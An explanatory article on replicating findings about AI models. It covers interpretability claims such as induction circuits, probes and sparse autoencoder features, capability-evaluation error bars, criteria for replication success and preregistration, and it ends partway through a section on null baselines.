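# Replicating reported findings about neural network internals and AI capabilities

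## What counts as replicating a finding about an AI model

Replication means repeating a study to learn whether its result holds. For AI models, the result may come from interpretability research, which describes what happens inside a model, such as which parts do a particular job or which internal pattern represents a particular idea. It may also come from capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do, usually as a score on a set of tasks. AI developers, universities and independent testing organisations publish both kinds of finding. Any of these findings may depend on an unlucky choice of data, a bug in a script or a peculiarity of one model version. Another attempt can expose such a fault only if it changes the part of the study that caused it, since rerunning a script with a bug, for example, gives the same wrong answer.

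### Ways of repeating a claim about a circuit

GPT-2 is a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and whose parameters anyone can download. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose a group reports that two of GPT-2's heads work together to continue repeated phrases. For example, "Ada Lovelace" has occurred once in a text, and now "Ada" appears again. The first head, called a previous-token head, has already recorded at "Lovelace" that "Ada" came before it. The second, called an induction head, matches the new "Ada" to that record and makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next token. Researchers call a set of components that work together a circuit, and this one an induction circuit. The group identifies the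 two heads and reports how much worse GPT-2 gets at continuing repeated phrases when they are disabled.

Reproduction means running the original code on the original data and model to see whether it gives the same numbers. In this example, another group downloads the script, the test sentences and GPT-2, then checks whether the script identifies the same attention heads and measures the same drop in performance.

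Replication is testing the same claim again with new data, newly written code or a new run of the experiment. For example, if a paper reports finding a circuit in GPT-2 using sentences with repeated phrases, another group might write new sentences of that kind, or use the published description to write its own code for disabling parts of the model, and then look for the circuit in the same GPT-2.

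Conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different model or method, usually because the original is unavailable. If the original study had used an unreleased model, for example, outsiders could look for an induction circuit in GPT-2 instead.

Generalisation, meaning whether a finding holds elsewhere, is a separate question from replication. Searching for a reported circuit in another model can be a conceptual replication or a test of generalisation, depending on how broad the original claim was. If the claim was that language models learn induction circuits, failing to find one in a comparable model counts against it. The same failure would not contradict a claim that two named heads in GPT-2 form an induction circuit, but it would show a limit to how far that finding generalises.

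Researchers also haven't settled how much must recur before two models have "the same" circuit. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways components in two models can correspond: they can do the same job, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to other components in a similar way, or occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights. Matching head numbers is not on the list, because a head's position within its layer is arbitrary.

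Trott tried out two of these senses, depth and timing, on previous-token heads. For each head he averaged the attention that every token in a sentence of n tokens pays to the token just before it:

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

where A(i, j) is the share of its attention that token i gives to token j. He computed R at 16 points in the training of Pythia, a family of open models, for four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and nine seeds of each size (a seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run). In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention emerged at around 1,000 training steps, after the model had processed roughly 2 billion tokens. The depth of the heads varied considerably more, especially between sizes. So the finding carried over well in timing and less well in position. The test covers one very simple behaviour in small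 models with the same training data, and Trott himself cautions that an attention pattern is not enough to establish what a head does.

Other authors use these terms differently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found scientific communities using "reproducibility" and "replicability" in opposite senses. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) then followed the minority usage, but it later swapped its two terms to match general usage, according to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023). Authors still disagree about what to call work that uses new code on old data. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) calls it "robust" and reserves "replicable" for the same analysis on different data. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by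 "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) counts new code, new data or both as replicability, which is closer to the definition above. It reviewed 101 papers that presented themselves as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and found that they covered eight different topics, including label quality and software maintenance. Only 15.8% dealt mainly with replicability as it defines the term.

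### What an interpretability finding consists of

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering a network in three steps: break it into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

Single neurons respond to several unrelated things, and so do attention heads. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that they claim stand for one concept. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary is learned in a separate training run with its own data, size and seed. A claim about an SAE feature therefore depends on two networks, and anyone who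 wants to reproduce it needs both.

To build a probe, the researcher starts instead from a concept, collects texts labelled for it, such as true and false statements, and fits a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations, so a probe may find information that plays no part in the model's answer. To show that the model uses the information, the researcher has to intervene. One way is steering, in which the researcher adds a vector, often the direction of a feature, to the activations and observes whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. For circuits, the usual intervention is to disable or replace components and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

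A circuit claim therefore includes the example texts, the type of intervention, the measure of performance and the cut-off for admitting a component, as well as the list of heads. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), swapping in different examples of the same concept may yield a substantially different circuit. The measure can also affect the result. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe a re-run that recovered an overlapping circuit but produced a correlation of 0.72, where the original report gave 0.66. The AI agent that carried out the original study had computed the correlation on only a subset of the examples.

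### What a capability score consists of

A capability evaluation gives a model a set of test items and grades each output by a scoring rule; the score is usually the average grade. The output depends on much besides the model, including the prompt and the sampling procedure. The prompt adds instructions and perhaps worked examples to each item, and Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that language models are extremely sensitive to small differences in wording. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling procedure picks one, often with some randomness, so the same item can get a right answer in one run and a wrong answer in another.

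The harness is the software that presents the items, collects the answers and scores them. It may score an answer by checking for an exact string or by having another model grade it. Michaelov and colleagues report that researchers have found systematic faults in every kind of automatic method for grading free text. Longer tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, also need a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and runs it through the task.

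A score therefore depends on the whole combination. If another group runs the same model and gets a different number, the cause may be an error in either study or a different prompt. Part of the combination is hidden when the model is closed, meaning that outsiders can reach it only through a product or programming interface. The provider may add its own instructions ahead of the user's text, filter the output or run undisclosed reasoning steps. An outsider then cannot tell whether the language model or the surrounding system produced the behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem.

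### What each kind of release permits

How a group can repeat a finding depends on what the original researchers have shared. The least they can share is a written description, which *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) classes as the minimal kind of reproducibility. The table covers each further item separately.

| Release | What outsiders can do with it | Kind of repeat |
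|---|---|---|
| Description only | Rebuild the method from the text | Replication if they can get the model, otherwise conceptual replication |
| Weights | Run a fixed version; read and change activations | Replication of claims about internals and about capabilities |
| Interface access | Send inputs and receive text | Replication of capability claims while the version lasts; only conceptual replication of claims about internals |
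| Code | Run the original analysis | Reproduction if model and data are also available, otherwise conceptual replication on another model |
| Prompts and settings | Give a model the same inputs again | Replication by a new run |
| Test items | Run the evaluation in another harness or on another model | Replication or conceptual replication |
| Transcripts of the model's outputs | Grade the recorded answers again | Reproduction of the scoring step only |
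| Item-level results | Recompute averages and margins of error | Reproduction of the statistics only |

Full reproduction requires the code, the data and the model. Outsiders who have many transcripts but no access to the model can check the grading, but they cannot learn whether the model would give the same answers again. Publishing test items can also inflate the scores of later models if the items end up in their training data.

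Michaelov and colleagues judge a closed model sufficient for an existence proof, which shows that some system can do a task at a certain level. They consider it sufficient for measuring or comparing models only in principle, because the provider would first have to guarantee stable versions, and they rule it out for work on internal mechanisms. Some claims can't be tested even with access to the weights. If the GPT-2 claim had also included the explanation that the circuit arises because repeated names are common in the training text, testing that explanation would require the training data and probably saved copies of the model from different stages of training. Repeating the training with several different seeds would make the test stronger.

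### Cheap re-runs and disappearing models

A psychologist who repeats an experiment has to recruit new participants, so agreement between the two studies is informative even if the method is identical. In machine learning, the model and the data are files that can be reused exactly. When researchers share their data, code and a sufficient description, the National Academies expect a re-run to return exactly the same values in many cases, but they add that a match does not show the computation is correct. If the script in the GPT-2 example disables the wrong heads by mistake, every re-run will disable the same wrong heads.

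Getting the same result from the same code and data rules out a misreported number, a missing file or a result that depends on the original machine. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) calls this technical replicability and treats it as a small part of the goal. The result should also hold on a new sample from the same source, and then in a different setting where the same concept applies.

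Even the technical part often fails. Bai and colleagues used an AI agent that could run code to check 30 interpretability projects, and compared its verdicts with those of human experts. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, mostly because of execution errors such as faulty model loading, mismatched array shapes and broken software environments. This is weak evidence about published papers, since AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects and a check counted as failed if it failed in any one of three runs. However, the errors also appeared in the human-written repositories.

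The ease of re-running code has also affected what researchers test. Raff and colleagues observe that in medicine and economics, where studies come with relatively little code, replication takes the least effort of any way to evaluate a result. Machine learning researchers have easier options, such as re-running existing code, so few of them rewrite a method from scratch, although new code is more likely to expose a bug.

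Researchers who don't have their own copy of a model may be unable to replicate a finding about it, because the company that provides the model can withdraw it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched 61,077 biomedical abstracts for named language models, using a version of GPT-4o to extract the names. They matched 8,931 mentions to the 50 most used models. In 42% of the mentions, the provider had already retired the model by the publication date or planned to do so within two years. Only 2.9% concerned models already retired on the day of publication, so for most of these papers the model was still available when the paper came out. The 42% figure is probably too low by now, because the team looked up retirement dates in July 2026, when GPT-4o, with about 15% of all mentions, had none. OpenAI has since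 scheduled its shutdown for 14 January 2027.

Once a provider announces that it will retire a hosted model, the notice period limits how long researchers have to repeat work on it. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it may give as little as two weeks for preview models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 30 September 2026 as the date of notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30 November as its retirement date. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, which makes later access possible but does not guarantee it. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Neither measure gives outsiders access to a model's activations.

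A model may also change while its name stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers in which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. If a researcher reports only "GPT-4", others can't tell which version's results they should try to match.

When the original model is closed or no longer available, researchers can attempt only a conceptual replication, and a failed one is hard to interpret. For example, researchers test whether an open-weight model has learned a rule of grammar by comparing the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and a minimally altered, incorrect one. Most closed models do not provide those probabilities, so researchers have to ask the model which sentence is correct. Michaelov and colleagues note that this instead tests how well the model answers questions about language,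 which favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. If the two tests disagree, the original claim may be wrong, the models may differ, or the question may have measured something else. Researchers cannot tell which from the result unless they decided beforehand what would count against the claim.

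## Deciding in advance what would confirm or refute the finding

A published finding usually combines several claims, and a replication can support some of them while undermining others. Before running anything, replicators need to list the claims, choose which to test, and decide what results would count for and against each.

### Splitting a finding into claims

Suppose a group trains a probe on the activations of BERT, an early open language model from Google, to predict whether a film review is positive or negative. The probe is right 70% of the time, and the group concludes that BERT has learned a concept of sentiment and uses it to fill in missing words. The table splits this invented finding into four claims and does the same for a score on a maths test.

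| Claim | Sentiment probe | Maths score | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect exists | The probe beats guessing | The model beats guessing | Performance at chance level on new data |
| It has this size | The probe is right 70% of the time | The model gets 80% right | A clearly different figure |
| This mechanism produces it | BERT uses the direction that the probe found | The model works out its answers | Removing the direction changes nothing; accuracy collapses on newly written questions |
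| It means what the authors say | Training gave BERT a concept of sentiment | The model is good at mathematics | An untrained network does as well; the model fails other maths tests |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment that separates the first claim from the last. It used a BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing, and recorded its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe still predicted sentiment with non-trivial accuracy. A random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can probably pick up on words such as "awful". If replicators trained the probe again on new reviews, they would find the effect again, perhaps at the same size, and the conclusion about learning could still be wrong. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard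 analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions.)

To test the last claim, replicators can run the same analysis on B networks with random weights. If the trained network scores higher than all of them, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if training made no difference) is 1/(B + 1). With 20 random networks, that is just below 0.05.

The same problem exists outside AI. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) points out that an original study and its replication may share a faulty measure or a confounding factor, so a misinterpreted result can replicate.

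Claims about mechanism are hard to settle because several mechanisms may fit the same data. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of how a network produced the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that differences in method made them impossible to compare directly. Repeating either experiment exactly would probably have confirmed that experiment's explanation. Replicators need an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results.

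A negative result can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that other pathways in a network can compensate for the loss of a component. The behaviour may therefore stay unchanged even if the disabled component had been producing it. A plan that treats "no change" as a refutation should also test for such backups, for example by disabling the suspected backup components.

### How far two scores can differ by chance

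Claims about whether an effect exists and how large it is depend on how precisely each study measured it. For example, if two groups run the same model on the same 198 questions and report 80% and 74%, they need to check whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the average score on the draw and the average over the whole population. If every answer is right or wrong, and s is the share of right answers to n questions, then

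SE = √[s(1 − s) / n]

Take the counts to be 158 and 146 correct answers, or 79.8% and 73.7%. The standard errors are 2.9 and 3.1 percentage points. If the two results were independent samples, the standard error of the gap would be

SE(gap) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²) = 4.2 points

Dividing the gap of 6.1 points by its standard error of 4.2 gives a z-value of about 1.4. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if z exceeds 1.96, which happens by chance about 5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, which is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −2.2 to 14.4 points, so the two groups may well agree.

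However, the groups used the same questions, and a question that is hard in one run is usually hard in the other. If both groups publish their item-level results, replicators can compute the difference dᵢ on each question (1 if only the first group's run got it right, −1 if only the second's did, otherwise 0) and use the spread of these differences around their average, d̄:

SE(paired) = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))]

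Suppose that only the first run was right on 20 questions and only the second on 8 (invented counts). The paired standard error is then 2.6 points, with a z-value of 2.3 and an interval from 0.9 to 11.2 points, so the gap is now significant. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using such approximations, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. An exact calculation is easy here. If each of the 28 questions on which the runs differed were equally likely to favor either run, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur about 3.6% of the time.

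The published percentages alone could not have settled this, because a split of 42 to 30 would produce the same two scores with a paired standard error of 4.3 points and, again, a z-value of 1.4.

A significant gap points to a difference in prompts, harnesses or settings, but it doesn't show which group was right. A gap that is not significant would also prove little with so few questions. Miller gives a formula for the number needed to detect a gap δ 80% of the time:

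n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d) / δ²

where Var(d) is the variance of the differences between the two runs. With the invented counts, detecting a gap of six points takes about 300 questions, and halving the gap to three points quadruples that to about 1,200.

If no more questions are available, replicators can ask each one several times and average the scores. In one of Miller's examples, which compares two models on 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the variation between questions.

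### What counts as one observation

Asking 198 questions ten times produces 1,980 answers, but n is still 198. Repeated answers show how the model does on those questions, and they carry no information about questions the test left out. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

Var(average) = [Var(x) + σ²/K] / n

Here x is the model's long-run score on a question, σ² is the average variance of a single answer around that score, and K is the number of answers per question. Increasing K reduces only the σ²/K term.

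Questions can also depend on each other. A reading test may have several questions on each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage tends to get all of them wrong. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. Miller corrects for clusters by adding the products of deviations within each one:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where s̄ is the average score and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions i and j in the same cluster. If the scores within a cluster always agree, the whole cluster counts as one observation. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which repeats the same school maths questions in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On another reading test, RACE-H, it barely changed. The software library *evalci* (2026)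 deals with clusters by resampling whole clusters at random to estimate the error, and it treats repeated answers to one question in the same way.

The right unit depends on the claim:

- For a claim about how well a model does on a kind of question, the unit is the question, or the cluster of questions.
- For a claim that the score doesn't depend on the wording of the instructions, the unit is the prompt. A thousand questions under one prompt are a sample of one.
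- For a claim about what a training method produces, the unit is the training run, so replicators need several seeds.
- For a claim about language models in general, the unit is the model.

Trott points out that researchers who map a circuit in GPT-2 using thousands of sentences have still studied only one model. Adding versions trained from different random seeds only partly helps, because models with the same design and training data are much more alike than models from different developers. Researchers also have no agreed way to draw a representative sample of language models, so a standard error across models is harder to interpret than one across questions.

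### Criteria for a successful replication

Once both studies have an estimate and a standard error, replicators need a rule for deciding whether the results agree. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 measures they could use, each of which addresses a different question.

The table gives six common rules. O and R are the original and replication estimates, SE_O and SE_R are their standard errors, and SE_D = √(SE_O² + SE_R²) is the standard error of their difference. The third column applies each rule to the scores of 80% and 74%, treated as independent samples. It assumes four-option questions, so the effect is the score minus the 25% expected from guessing. The last column comes from Tyner and colleagues, who retested 274 claims from 164 social science papers. Not every rule applied to every paper.

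| Criterion | Replication succeeds if | 80% and 74% | Papers replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign and significance | O and R have the same sign and both exceed 1.96 standard errors | Success | 49% |
| Original inside the replication's interval | \|O − R\| ≤ 1.96 × SE_R | Success, barely | 29% |
| Prediction interval | \|O − R\| ≤ 1.96 × SE_D | Success | 51% |
| Small telescopes | R is not significantly below the effect that the original had a 33% chance of detecting | Success | 69% |
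| Replication Bayes factor | R is at least, say, 3 times as probable under the original's estimate as under no effect | Success | 50% |
| Equivalence test | \|O − R\| + 1.645 × SE_D < a margin chosen beforehand (here 5 points) | Not shown | 45% |

The 74% counts as a successful replication under five of the six rules. With the invented item-level results, SE_D falls to the paired value of 2.6 points, and the same gap fails the prediction-interval rule.

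Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, calculated how often most of these rules lead to the right conclusion. They chose the true effects, took the sample sizes from Tyner and colleagues' project, and assumed that the original result was significant, as published results usually are. That assumption matters because a small study of a weak effect reaches significance mainly when chance has inflated its estimate.

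**Same sign and significance** tests whether an effect exists, but not its size. A large replication in which a model beats guessing by 5 points passes, even if the original reported 50. A small replication can miss a real effect. For a true correlation of 0.1, van Aert and colleagues found that the rule worked well only with replications of about 2,200 participants.

Checking whether the replication's confidence interval contains the original estimate is a poor test because it treats the original estimate as exact. If two equally large studies measure the same true effect, each study's 95% interval contains the other's estimate only about 83% of the time. *Prediction Interval* calls it a misconception to expect 95%. A larger replication makes the problem worse, since its interval is narrower and misses the original estimate more often. Van Aert and colleagues advise against using this test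 at all.

**The prediction interval** corrects this by including the uncertainty of both studies. But when the original study is small, the interval is so wide that almost any result falls inside it. Van Aert and colleagues found that it often failed to detect real differences when the original had 97 participants, even if the replication had 10,000. Failing to detect a difference is also not evidence that the two effects are equal.

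**"Small telescopes"**, a test by the methodologist Uri Simonsohn, checks whether the original study was large enough to detect the effect that the replication found. The benchmark is the effect that the original had a 33% chance of detecting, roughly 1.5 × SE_O. Sweetman and Newman, in *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*, applied the test to a psychology experiment with 20 people per group. The benchmark was a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, and the replication's whole confidence interval lay above it. The test is a poor measure of whether the two estimates agree. A very large original study has a tiny benchmark, so a replication can pass with an effect much smaller than the original's. An imprecise replication may also pass because it can't rule out an effect as large as the benchmark.

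**The replication Bayes factor** compares two predictions for the new data:

BF = p(new data | the effect is as the original estimated, with its uncertainty) / p(new data | no effect)

It can provide strong evidence for no effect, which a significance test can't. But it compares only these two possibilities. If a large original study found a correlation of 0.3 and the true value in the replication is 0.1, the new data may fit "no effect" better than the original estimate, even though the effect is real. The result also depends on the threshold. Van Aert and colleagues used 3, while the 50% in the table comes from a threshold of 1.

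**The equivalence test** is the only one of the six that can show that two effects are close. It succeeds if the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. Its weak point is the choice of margin. Van Aert and colleagues used a difference of 0.2 between correlations, so a real correlation of 0.1 counts as equivalent to no correlation. The test also needs a lot of data. With 97 participants in the original and 215 in the replication, it never found equivalence, even when the true effects were identical. Van Aert and colleagues recommend it only when both studies are large. The need for data is less of an obstacle for AI evaluations than for psychology, since running a model on another thousand questions is often cheap, provided the questions exist.

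Sign and significance is therefore a reasonable rule for deciding whether an effect exists, if the replication is large. An equivalence test with a justified margin is better for a claim about the effect's size. None of the six rules can test a claim about mechanism or meaning.

### When the original reports zero events

Some findings depend on an event never having occurred, such as a false alarm from a monitoring probe. The standard error formula doesn't work in these cases, because with s = 0 it gives an error of zero, as if the researchers had proved that the event is impossible.

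A better approach is to find the highest true rate u that is still compatible with the result. The chance of no events in n independent trials is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials with no false positives | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

If an original study reports 0 false positives in 30 trials and a replication finds 2 in 100, the results do not conflict, because at a true rate of 2%, 30 trials would produce no false positives more than half the time. The same reasoning applies to concept-injection experiments, in which researchers add a concept's vector to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices an injected concept. Trials without an injection show how often the model falsely reports one.

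The trials have to be independent. If 100 trials consist of ten prompts run ten times each, and the model always responds the same way to a given prompt, there are only ten observations and the upper limit is 26%.

### Preregistration

Tyner and colleagues judged largely the same set of replications by 13 criteria for success and found success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the criterion. Anyone who chooses the criterion after seeing the results can often get the verdict they want. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by having researchers record the claim, design, sample size, analysis and criterion in a public, time-stamped document before they collect the data.

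Replicators can register more than one criterion. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* preregistered four secondary measures alongside statistical significance. Of its 26 replications, 14 succeeded by significance and 15 by the small telescopes criterion, but a Bayes factor showed strong evidence for the original claim in only 9. Preregistering all these measures lets readers see how much the verdict depends on which one is used.

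To find the components behind a behaviour, interpretability researchers often copy activations from a run on one prompt into a run on an altered prompt and measure how much of the original answer returns. Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of altered prompt can create spurious effects. Which components look most important can also depend on whether researchers measure the answer's probability or the raw score from which the model computes it. The plan should therefore specify the prompts and the measure, as well as the comparison with random networks.

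Researchers can still change a plan, as long as they report the change. Heyard and colleagues preregistered their review before screening any papers and recorded where they later departed from the protocol. Preregistration doesn't repair a bad measure, and it suits exploratory work poorly, because such work is meant to find hypotheses. In AI research, a trial run may also take only minutes, so someone can look at the results first and register afterwards. Testing on questions written after the registration date makes this harder.

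For the 198-question test, a plan could specify the exact model version and prompt, count unanswered questions as wrong, and require a paired comparison with the original item-level results. It could set a margin of 5 points and use the 90% interval for the gap, which matches the equivalence test in the table. The replication would confirm the score if the whole interval lay within 5 points of zero, refute it if the whole interval lay more than 5 points from zero, and be inconclusive otherwise. With the invented counts, the 90% interval runs from 1.7 to 10.4 points, so the replication is inconclusive even though the two scores differ significantly. The groups would need more questions to decide.

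## Re-running an interpretability method on the same model

A capability test score is a single number, and its margin of error depends largely on how many questions the test has. Interpretability methods produce more complicated results, such as a dictionary of features or a list of the components in a circuit, and these may change with a different random seed or sample of texts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) therefore treats the methods as estimators, meaning procedures that use limited data to estimate something unknown. When a published feature does not appear in a second run, replicators can interpret the failure only if they know how often the method loses features between runs on the same model.

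They can find out in five steps:

1. Run the method again with a different seed and everything else unchanged.
2. Go back to the first seed and change the data, either by resampling the original examples or by collecting new ones.
3. Change the settings one at a time, such as the size of the dictionary or the type of intervention.
4. Match the outputs of each pair of runs and measure how much they overlap.
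5. Run the same analysis on a baseline in which it should find nothing, such as a network with random weights.

### Matching the features of two sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) store their features in no particular order, so feature 12 in one run has no special relation to feature 12 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched features across runs in three steps.

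They began by comparing every feature in one SAE with every feature in the other. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstructed activations. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Unrelated vectors with many entries are usually close to perpendicular. Two random vectors with 512 entries have a cosine about 0.035 away from zero on average.

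Next, Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. It finds the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing the two most similar features first would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65.

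A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two training runs that differed only in their seed produced SAEs that shared 30% of their features. These SAEs had 131,000 features each and were trained on one layer of Meta's open model Llama 3 8B. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42%. Comparing more seeds increased the matches only a little. In a set of nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

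Features that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but some of the unmatched features were also easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages.

Replicators also need to check that the seeds differ. The Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE. Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably enabled another group to match Gemma Scope features across neighbouring layers.

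### What remains of the 30% figure

The overlap depends heavily on the SAE's design and training. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was also lower for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each token, than for ReLU SAEs, which penalise the total strength of the active features. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features recurred.

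Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs. This is compatible with the 30% figure because GPT-2 is a smaller model, the dictionaries had only an eighth as many features, and the matching criterion ignored the encoder vectors.

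Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table compares four kinds of SAE that have the same size and similar numbers of active features. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE type | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
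|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several values of k at once) | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (learns an activation threshold for each feature) | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the SAEs that reconstruct the activations best are also the least stable. SAEs with high overlap between seeds may therefore describe the activations less completely.

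To measure what the unstable features contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features also responded more often to superficial patterns in the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

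Many unstable features may be different descriptions of the same part of the activations. For example, one SAE might describe a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the space, but the highest cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is 0.67, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the space spanned by one SAE's unstable features closely approximated the space spanned by another's. When they created artificial data with some of the true features in a common plane, those features reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others almost always reappeared. They caution that this shows a possible cause of instability, not that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

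More training data makes SAE features more stable, but only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For a TopK variant on Google's open model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that matched the reference rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 28.9% at 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with these smaller amounts of data, so two SAEs can reconstruct about equally well and still contain mostly different features.

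These percentages do not measure the effect of changing the seed. Two of the three matched example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same position in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same random weights. If they did, different seeds would probably produce even less overlap.

The share of features that recur across seeds can be misleading, because a change in training can raise it by reducing the number of usable features. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Among features that remained usable after training, the share that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. At the setting where they counted usable features, the penalty had reduced the number from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of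 shared features therefore rose from under about 330 to about 600.

The 30% figure is still a valid measurement for one large TopK SAE under a strict criterion, but it is not a general property of SAEs, and it does not mean that the other 70% of features are noise. Later results showing that unstable features contribute little come mainly from GPT-2 and dictionaries of 16,384 features, so the unmatched features in Llama 3 8B may matter more. A list of features from a single run is still a poor inventory of the concepts in a model, and anyone making a claim about one feature should check that it recurs in SAEs trained with other seeds.

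### Baselines that should find nothing

A result can recur in every run and still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a brain-scan study whose error came from testing many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of pure noise produce about 50 "significant" results. A standard correction removes most of these false positives.

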